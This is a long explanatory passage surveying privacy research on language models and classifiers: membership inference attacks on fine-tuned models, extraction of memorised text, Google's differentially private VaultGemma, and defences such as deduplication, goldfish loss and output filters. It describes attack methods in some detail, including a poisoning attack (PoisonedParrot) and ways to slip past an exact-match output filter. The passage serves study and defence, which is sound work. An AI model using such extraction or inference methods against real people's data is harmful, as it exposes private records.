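Fine-tuning datasets are usually small, and developers often train on them several times, so each record influences the model more than a pretraining record does. If the developer started from a public model, an attacker can also download that model and compare its behavior with the fine-tuned model's.

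*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses this comparison in an attack called EZ-MIA. The attack looks only at places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. Training on a text raises the probability of the right token at such places, often without making it the top prediction, but changes little where the model already predicts the right token confidently. EZ-MIA divides the total increase in the right tokens' log-probabilities at these places by the total decrease. If fine-tuning raised the log-probability by 1.2 and 0.6 at two places and lowered it by 0.3 at a third, the score is 1.8 / 0.3 = 6. A high score suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

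The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for three epochs on 10,000 passages from XSum, a collection of news articles. The EZ-MIA attack identified 82.6% of the training passages at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 31.4% for the best earlier attack. They repeated the test with larger models and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

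| Model | Members found after training all the weights | Members found after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The result for GPT-2 with LoRA is close to the 1% that guessing would give. This makes it unlikely that the attack was just detecting some difference between the two sets of news articles, because that would have helped it equally in both columns. But LoRA isn't reliable protection, since on another news dataset EZ-MIA found 46.7% of the members after LoRA training of Llama-2.

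Models trained on medical text can also reveal which records they were trained on. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) put related text in the prompt and measured how much it helped the model predict a candidate record. The related text helps less with records from the training data, because the model has already learned most of what it can about them. On a model fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors, the attack had an AUC of 0.942.

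Attackers can also train a classifier to recognise which texts a model was trained on. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows which texts they used, so they can produce as many labelled examples as they need. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on 30 combinations of datasets and transformer models, the standard design for language models. On transformers it hadn't seen before, it found 37.5% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.0% for EZ-MIA. It also worked on three models that weren't transformers, with AUCs from 0.936 to 0.972.

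They conclude that this leakage is intrinsic to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for giving the right next token a high probability. Their results do suggest that switching to another design won't prevent it. But the LoRA results show that leakage can vary enormously under the same objective, so developers still have some control over it.

All three attacks on fine-tuned models need token probabilities, and the two that compare the model with its earlier version also need that version or a similar model. An outsider who receives only text from a commercial service can't run any of them as described.

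### What increases memorisation

Repeated training on the same text makes members easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for one epoch on a full dataset and another for two epochs on half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. In another experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack found fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones.

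Repeating data during fine-tuning makes it easier to identify, even for an attacker who tolerates few false positives. At a 1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA identified 54.1% of GPT-2-XL's fine-tuning records after one epoch and 90.2% after three. Because one epoch was enough to expose over half of the records, repetition alone can't explain why fine-tuning leaks more than pretraining. Duplicates within a dataset also appear to increase leakage, since Duan and colleagues found less of it in models trained on a deduplicated version of their data.

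The effect of model size on leakage depends on how much training data the model gets. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, larger models leaked more when trained on a fixed set of about 8.3 million examples. The pattern disappeared when larger models got proportionally more data, as developers usually give them. A model with 85 million parameters then had the highest AUC, and the model with a billion had one of the lowest.

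Using less data doesn't always increase leakage. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with around a million examples and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger datasets.

Models also partly forget examples from early in training. Later examples were generally easier to detect, as were longer ones. Training order is usually random, so two people with similar records in the same dataset can face different risks.

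### From a high score to a particular person

Nearly all these experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, but an attacker who tests everyone in a city against a clinic's model would be looking for a small minority. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 people were in the training data. An attack that performed as well as EZ-MIA did on the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 would correctly identify about 83 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. On Llama-2, EZ-MIA found 98.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, which here would mean identifying 98 people correctly and flagging about 100 wrongly. The attack is far more dangerous to someone the attacker already has good reason to think is a patient there.

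*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that when LiRA flagged a record as training data, it was nearly always right in the usual tests. It was much less reliable when training records were rare among those tested, the model was well trained to avoid overfitting, and the attacker had to set the cut-off using reference models. The records that LiRA flagged most confidently also changed considerably from one run to the next, although its overall ranking of records remained informative.

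Hayes and colleagues found the same instability in language models. The final version of their study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), reports that many of the attacks' decisions about whether a particular text was in the training data are statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, because they depend on random details of training. An operator can use these attacks to compare how much two models leak overall, but a single run is weak evidence about which people are at risk.

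In one test of EZ-MIA, the non-members it wrongly flagged as training data averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. Someone whose record is a brief note would therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Another source of error is text that closely resembles a training record. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 128 copies of a language model on different selections of news articles. Many of the articles had near-duplicates, such as another newspaper's version of the same agency report. They set LiRA's cut-off in the usual way, to give a 1% false positive rate on models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. When a model had trained on a near-duplicate but not on the article itself, LiRA labelled the article a member 99.7% of the time.

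Even a few near-duplicates can therefore make a test unreliable. If 5% of the non-members have one in the training data, a nominal false positive rate of 1% becomes 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99.7%, or about 5.9%. Removing close matches before training didn't solve the problem, because the less similar versions left behind still caused false positives in over 90% of cases at a nominal rate of 5%. Paraphrases with almost no shared wording did so in only 10%, so the attack was responding mostly to wording.

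Duan and colleagues found the opposite error in pretrained models. When they changed a few words in a member, the attacks confidently labelled it a non-member. The changes may have raised the text's loss by making it less natural, whereas every version of a news report is ordinary prose. Fine-tuning also leaves a stronger trace than pretraining does, and a near-duplicate can share it.

It may not matter to a patient whether a model was trained on their exact record or a near-duplicate. If a clinic trained a model on a slightly different copy of someone's discharge letter, a positive result still reveals that the person was treated there. But a newspaper that accuses a developer of using its article needs to rule out near-duplicates, because the developer may have licensed the same report from another publisher.

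## Experiments on the cost of differentially private training

Differential privacy (DP) puts a proven limit on every membership inference attack, including those that work well on fine-tuned models. A developer can't learn from the proofs how good the protected model will be, so someone has to train one and test it. The most ambitious attempt is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it from scratch with an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>-10</sup> for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

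### How Google trained VaultGemma

According to the technical report, *VaultGemma*, the model has 26 layers and an architecture similar to that of Gemma 2, an earlier family of open Google models. Google also reused the Gemma 2 training data, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. VaultGemma stands out for the size of its batches, the groups of examples used for each update of the weights. Each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, so training processed about 53 trillion tokens and used each sequence about four times on average. Google kept the sequences short to free up computing power for these batches.

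Large batches reduce the effect of the noise that DP-SGD adds to each update. Google set the noise in each parameter to 0.614 times the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, the noise's total length is about 31,600 times (the square root of a billion) its typical size in one parameter. With a batch of 1,000, the noise in the averaged gradient would be about 19 times as long as the clipping limit, while the useful part could be no longer than the limit. With a batch of 518,000 sequences, the noise is about 4% of the limit.

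### Why private models are smaller

Google chose these settings using the scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They could predict the loss from the model's size, the number of updates and the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise left in the averaged gradient.

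All the training runs used batches of 1,024, and the effects of larger batches were calculated instead of testing each size. This shortcut was risky, but VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the prediction from a refined version of the method.

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed. In ordinary training, many small batches work about as well as a few large ones, so a developer with more computing power can use much of it to train a bigger model. Differentially private training needs more of it for large batches, which leaves less for a bigger model. McKenna and colleagues found that with 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. In most settings, the best private model was at least ten times smaller.

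The usual advice for ordinary training is about 20 tokens per parameter. For differentially private training with ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, and VaultGemma used about 53,000. Under the ordinary rule, the same computing power could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters.

More computing power eventually stops helping. With one sequence from each of 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss barely improved beyond 10<sup>20</sup> operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. Lowering the loss further would take more data or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10<sup>23</sup> operations. VaultGemma reached that size with a much smaller ε, but its privacy guarantee protects individual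 sequences rather than people, and its dataset contains about 13 billion sequences.

Noise also does more damage in wider networks, which have more neurons in each layer. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that the useful part of a gradient lies in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them. When noise dominates and the developer adjusts the learning rate to keep the updates a stable size, quadrupling a network's width roughly halves the useful part of each update. The paper derives rules for tuning a small private model and transferring its learning rate to a larger one. This saves much of the work of tuning, but the noise still affects the large model.

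VaultGemma's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, calls it the largest open language model pretrained with DP at the time of its release. No larger one appears to have followed in 2026. Google's product page, *VaultGemma*, describes only the billion-parameter version. Researchers were still using VaultGemma as their example of a privately pretrained model in November 2026.

### What VaultGemma can do

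Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
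| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma does little better than guessing on the harder science questions, and it recalls far fewer facts than Gemma 3. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, describes the model as comparable to non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That seems fair, since the model beats GPT-2 on three of the six tests they share and loses on the other three. Private training may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also benefits from a newer design and training method.

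In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with GPT-2 and with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the text. Another language model then split the text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were accurate, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

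Wikipedia's editors created those science articles after 2020, so GPT-2 can't have been trained on them. VaultGemma probably was, but this seems to have given it no advantage. VaultGemma did better than GPT-2 on articles about AI, with 43.2% of claims accurate compared with 27.7%, but Gemma 2 reached 49.4%.

### Whether VaultGemma memorised text

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data. The testers gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of them different. VaultGemma produced no matches, although every non-private Gemma model they tested produced some. If the samples were representative, the true match rate for randomly chosen training text is probably below three in a million.

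In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi reported that VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of their test passages exactly. They had chosen passages that a model was likely to memorise. The passages came from a public benchmark built on the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Each appeared at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens had only one continuation there. The benchmark excluded trivial passages, such as those that repeat a word over and over. Of 15,000 passages, 14,460 remained usable after conversion to VaultGemma's tokens.

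On the same passages, Gemma 2 2B reproduced 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of VaultGemma's size, reproduced 10.7%. Private training was therefore associated with a reduction of only about 30% for repeated text, and some of that may reflect VaultGemma's weaker abilities. VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% with five attempts per passage and fell to 4.3% when it had to produce 75 tokens instead of 50.

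The guarantee covers each sequence separately, so repetition across training sequences could explain why VaultGemma recited text. In one of Diwan and colleagues' examples, the model received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters that identifies a file, and produced the second half. A blind guess would be right about once in 10<sup>24</sup> attempts. The group privacy formula gives the highest chance of success that the guarantee allows, given the number of training sequences that contained the string.

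| Sequences containing the string | Highest chance of reproducing it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 13 or more | No limit |

Five copies of a random string are too few to explain why a model reliably recites it, but about a dozen are enough. VaultGemma's training data could easily contain that many. Five is only the minimum number of appearances in the Pile, which is much smaller than Google's dataset. Google also sampled documents repeatedly, which could add more copies. For example, a string found in five documents would appear 15 times if each document were included three times. Less random passages, such as standard legal wording, need fewer copies because a model can partly predict them anyway.

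The 7.6% figure is consistent with both the guarantee and Google's own test, which mostly sampled text that appears rarely. It shows that a small ε per sequence can leave repeated text exposed. But nobody outside Google can check whether all of these passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data, or how often. Diwan and colleagues also didn't compare the results with those for similar passages the model had never seen, so some of the matches may be good predictions rather than memorized text.

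Diwan and colleagues have weaker evidence about personal information. They sent VaultGemma 200 prompts, such as the start of a sentence giving someone's email address, with a common first name filled in. In two cases (1%), they matched the output to a real person through a web search. One was a council employee whose details were on public websites. The 1% figure is a very rough estimate, because six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and at the setting they used, the same prompt always gives the same answer. A model could also produce a real address by combining a common name with an organisation's usual email format. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that these results aren't calibrated evidence of memorisation.

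Google's announcement recommends a guarantee for each person, instead of each sequence, wherever developers can match data to users.

### Private fine-tuning

DP lowers performance less when it applies only to fine-tuning, because the model has already learned the language and many facts before any noise is added. Still, *DP-SelFT* (2026), which proposes a more selective way to fine-tune privately, cites losses of several percentage points on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, even with LoRA.

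A loss of a few points can cancel most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They tested it on topics whose articles were newer than its pretraining data. The table gives the share of the model's claims that were accurate.

| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
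| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, private fine-tuning kept about a fifth of the improvement at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. It kept just over a third on science topics, where the model could draw more on what it had already learned. The difference between ordinary training and ε = 16 on AI topics wasn't statistically significant, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Measuring quality by how well the model predicts the next token, as is common, would have hidden the problem, because the private model often scored better on this measure while getting more facts wrong.

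The same researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none, even those it saw 900 times in total. VaultGemma's ε is much smaller, yet it reproduces some repeated text. Its very large dataset and batches leave far less noise in each update, so ε alone doesn't determine what a private model can learn.

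Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether private fine-tuning protects repeated personal details. They inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the fine-tuned models with the text that preceded each one. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B revealed 46.9% of the details that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. After fine-tuning with DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any, even after 50 repetitions and with ten attempts at each. For a detail repeated 50 times, the formal guarantee is only ε = 250, which is no protection, so DP-SGD did far better against this simple attack than its guarantee implies.

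But the models became much worse at the tasks they were learning. The table shows their accuracy at sorting news by topic and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | News, ordinary | News, ε = 5 | Inference, ordinary | Inference, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
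| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The inference task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, so the noise was responsible for the loss. Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 and the same learning rate for private and ordinary training, to keep the comparison simple. Larger batches and separate tuning would probably have reduced the loss. They might also have helped the private models learn the personal details, so it is unclear how much of the protection would remain in a better model.

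VaultGemma's private pretraining didn't protect the data that Noor and colleagues added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 45.8% of the details that had appeared 50 times in that data. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data either, which is Google's main argument for training VaultGemma privately from the start. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning made no significant difference to what GPT-J had learned in pretraining, and private details that a model has already memorised may also persist.

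Google has since promoted private fine-tuning too. In the conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) presented software for companies that want to train on their own data. Its stated aim is to protect only that data.

### Which groups lose the most accuracy

An average loss of accuracy can hide a much larger loss for some groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show this for DP-SGD. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With an ε of about 6.2, it recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

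This happened because of how DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, so clipping to a length of 1 weakened the 8s most. A typical batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, too few to stand out from the noise. With clipping alone, the model still recognised 93% of 8s, so most of the damage came from combining clipping with noise. The long-tail argument can't explain the damage, because it concerns examples that are nearly alone in their class, and the model had 500 8s to learn from.

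Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. They trained a model to classify faces by gender using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. When they trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative, private training reduced accuracy more on African-American English than on standard American English. Factors other than rarity also mattered, since a private model trained on wildlife photographs did well on reptiles even though relatively few of the photographs showed them.

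Later researchers found that unequal accuracy losses have causes besides underrepresentation. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that they can occur with a large ε and with groups of equal size. Even a majority group can lose more accuracy if its data is more complex and so produces larger gradients. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical study, attributes unequal losses to clipping, imbalanced data and differences in the strength of the features that identify each group.

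Researchers often train private models with settings that worked for an ordinary model. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues proposed that choosing settings specifically for private training could remove the disparity. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings for each. Tuning the settings often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness, but it didn't reliably remove the disparity. The results also depended on the measure. When models predicted people's incomes, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. Trying many settings on the private data also adds to the total privacy loss.

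## Experiments on cheaper protections for training data

Differentially private training reduces accuracy and takes more computing power, so developers also use defences with smaller drawbacks but no formal guarantee. Most of these defences for language models are designed to stop the model from reciting its training text, while most of those for classifiers are designed to stop membership inference. A defence can work well against one of these attacks and barely affect the other.

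### Removing duplicates

Text from the web is full of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appears 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They wrote two programs to remove such repeats. The first joins all the documents into one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts copies of a passage next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbours, and it deletes any repeat of at least 50 tokens. The second compares whole documents by the short phrases they contain and removes near-duplicates, such as one news report with two different headers.

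Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and cleaned data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel later generated a million samples from each of these models and counted the training passages in them, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) measured how many passages the same models had memorised among those that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data.

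| Test | Original data | Exact repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unprompted output copied from the data | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| Different 400-character training passages in the samples | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| Share of passages memorised | 3.6% | 1.2% |

In the last test, the attacker already has the beginning of each passage, which may be why the improvement is only threefold. Removing duplicates seems to help less against an attacker who has part of the text.

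Deduplication makes models recite less of their training data because the rate at which they recite a passage rises much faster than the number of times it is repeated. Kandpal and colleagues found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. But deduplication did little against the best of their three membership tests, which compares the model's predictions with another model's. That test's AUC for telling copied text from new text in the model's output was 0.88 before deduplication and 0.87 after.

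The cleaned datasets were up to 19% smaller, which made training cheaper, and the models predicted new text as well as before or better. Lee and colleagues mention some possible drawbacks that they didn't test. Deleting repeated text could hurt a model that may need to memorise facts to answer questions without looking them up, and it can remove an author's credit while leaving the author's words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes deduplication as standard practice and the computing power required as the main obstacle to doing it thoroughly on trillions of tokens.

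Near-copies are a harder problem. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, studied "copyright traps", invented passages that an author hides in a text to detect later whether a model trained on it. They put ten copies of each 100-token trap into a fine-tuning dataset, changing some tokens in each copy.

| Traps in the data | AUC of membership inference |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
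| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in each | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in each | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Changing four evenly spaced tokens let the traps get past a program that deletes repeats of 50 tokens. Such near-copies also occur naturally. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated passages that the researchers examined had at least one near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

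A more aggressive program would catch these but still miss looser copies, like the ones that misled membership tests after Liu and colleagues removed close matches from their news articles.

Repetition does not explain all memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that in datasets with many duplicates, the number of copies of a passage strongly predicted whether a model would memorise it. But its main experiments are about the memorisation that remains after exact and near-duplicates are removed.

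### Leaving tokens out of the training loss

A developer can also change what the model learns from each passage. The "goldfish loss", which Hans, Wen and colleagues introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), excludes the model's predictions for a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four. The model still reads those tokens as context but never learns to produce them. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to predict each excluded token without having learned it, and a wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original.

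A model that has memorised a passage well enough to get each token right 99.9% of the time will reproduce 256 tokens perfectly in 77% of attempts. If it has to guess every third token because it never learned them, and guesses correctly 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 1%. For a 16-token passage, the same change lowers the figure from 98% to 75%.

The gaps have to be in the same places in every copy of a passage, or the model would eventually learn all of it. Hans and colleagues therefore choose each gap with a fixed rule based on the 13 tokens before it.

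In the harshest test, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each 100 times. The model could reproduce 84 of them word for word after ordinary training, but none after training with one token in four left out. In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed 2,000 articles, repeated 50 times each, into 20 billion tokens of training text. With a third or a quarter of tokens left out, the model's continuations were mostly no closer to the articles than those of a model that had never seen them.

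The main drawback is extra training. Leaving out a quarter of the tokens means the model must process about 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. With this extra training, it predicted new text as well as an ordinary model.

Membership inference still worked against the goldfish loss. After ordinary training, a simple loss-based test identified over 95% of the repeated articles at a 0.1% false positive rate. The goldfish loss reduced this to below 10%, but a test that also accounted for how easily each text compresses still identified well over 60%. Hans and colleagues also tried to extract text by tracking 30 possible continuations at once to find the most likely one. This rarely succeeded when the loss left out one token in three, but worked better when the gaps were further apart.

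Others have since tested the method on larger models. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers continued training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages, leaving out half the tokens. The smaller model recited about as little of these pages as of pages outside that training. The larger model recited slightly more, probably because it had memorised some of the missing tokens during its original pretraining. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) left out only 2% of tokens. After a model with 8 billion parameters had trained on book passages 128 times, its continuations scored below 0.4 for overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect copy. After ordinary training, most scored above 0.95.

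Short secrets may get much less protection than long passages. If a phone number takes up four tokens, the model learns it as usual when none of the four is left out. The chance of that is about 32% when the developer leaves out one token in four, and about 92% when the developer leaves out 2% of tokens.

*PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes an attack that the goldfish loss mostly fails to stop. The attacker plants short fragments of a copyrighted text in many training documents, so that the model learns to reproduce the text. Each fragment is shorter than the 13 tokens that determine a gap, so those tokens include surrounding words, and the gaps differ from one document to the next because the surrounding words do. Basing the gaps on only three tokens weakened the attack slightly, but would stop the model learning many common phrases.

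The two Apertus models, open language models from Switzerland, were trained at full scale with the goldfish loss, and their verbatim recall stayed at its baseline level. According to *Apertus* (2025), the larger, 70-billion-parameter model averages 67.5% on general language tests, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of that size, but 58.9% on tests of factual knowledge, compared with 66.7% for Llama. Apertus and Llama also had different training data, so the goldfish loss may not be responsible for the gap.

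### Blocking or removing text after training

An operator can check a model's answers instead of changing the model. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues studied this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), using a Bloom filter, a compact table that can quickly check whether a passage is in the training data. The filter detects only exact matches, but language models often produce near-copies of their training text. A user may get a passage past the filter by asking for it in capital letters or with different punctuation. The filter can also leak information. If an attacker asks the model to repeat a passage and the system stops halfway, that suggests the passage was in the training data.

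Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The reliable way is to delete the data and retrain from the start, but this takes far too much computation to do for every request. Lighter methods train the existing model a little further so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. Hans and colleagues regard these as suitable only for final touch-ups and think it better to prevent memorisation. If traces of the text remain in the weights, someone who has the weights may be able to recover it with more training. An attacker who kept the old version of the model can also compare it with the new one to see which records the developer removed.

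Near-copies in the training data also limit unlearning. Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without eight slightly altered versions of a photograph. Including the altered versions made it hard for an attacker to tell whether the model had also trained on the original. The attacker's advantage over guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.11. Deleting only the original would therefore change such a model very little.

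### Hiding confidence scores

MemGuard, a defence from 2019, adds noise to a classifier's confidence scores before the user sees them. It chooses the noise to mislead the kind of program an attacker would use to recognise training records. The predicted label doesn't change, so the model's accuracy stays the same, but customers who need reliable probabilities get distorted ones.

In 2021, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues defeated this type of defence with attacks that ignore the scores. In a label-only attack, the attacker can show the model several versions of a photograph, such as mirrored copies or copies shifted by a few pixels, and count how many it labels correctly. Models tend to label more versions correctly if they were trained on the photograph.

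A newer defence, HAMP, has the same weakness. It trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. Aerni and colleagues found that the standard LiRA attack identified only 2.1% of training photographs at a 0.1% false positive rate, while a label-only attack using 18 versions of each photograph identified almost three times as many. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, argues that MemGuard also fails against attacks that use explanations of which parts of an input influenced the answer.

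### Combining several models into one

SELENA, which Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues published in 2022, changes the training instead. The developer trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then collects predictions for each training example from only the models that did not train on it. The developer trains a final model on these predictions, so it should behave much the same on training examples as on new ones. SELENA is similar to PATE, but needs no public data and adds no noise.

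Tang and colleagues proved that querying the 25 models about a single example reveals nothing about whether that example was in the data. Aerni and colleagues defeated this protection by using a second, similar example. Suppose the data contains a photograph of a dog with the wrong label "frog", and a nearly identical photograph. When the developer queries the models on the second photograph, some of those used were trained on the first and label the second "frog". The final model learns this mistake, which reveals that the mislabelled photograph was in the data.

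At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack identified 13.8% of mislabelled photographs without duplicates and 52.7% of those whose duplicate was in the data half the time. The duplicate's absence in the other half limited the attack to about 50%. When the duplicate was always present, the attack found 99.7%. Aerni and colleagues found some such pairs in CIFAR-10, the standard collection of small photographs they used for all their tests, although Tang and colleagues had thought them unlikely in practice.

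### Testing the most vulnerable records

Aerni and colleagues tested HAMP, SELENA and three other defences. RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level. Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on images without labels and uses labels only to train the last layer. Data-free distillation trains a first model on the private images, uses it to generate artificial ones, and trains a second model on those.

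Most earlier tests had reported how many records an attack could identify across a whole dataset, which can hide a high risk to individual records. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA identified about 4% of training photographs overall, but it identified the most vulnerable one 99.9% of the time.

Training thousands of models for every defence would be impractical, so the researchers used 500 "canaries", examples designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. They trained 64 models for each defence and included each canary in the training data for half of them. For most defences, the canaries were photographs with random wrong labels, because a model is unlikely to give a photograph its wrong label unless it has memorised it. Self-supervised learning mostly ignores labels, so for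 that defence they used unusual images from another collection. They also attacked the part of the network that learns without labels, which assumes the attacker has access to the model's internals.

The last two columns of the table give the share of training examples the attacks found at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Defence | Accuracy | Usual test | Canaries and adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
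| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
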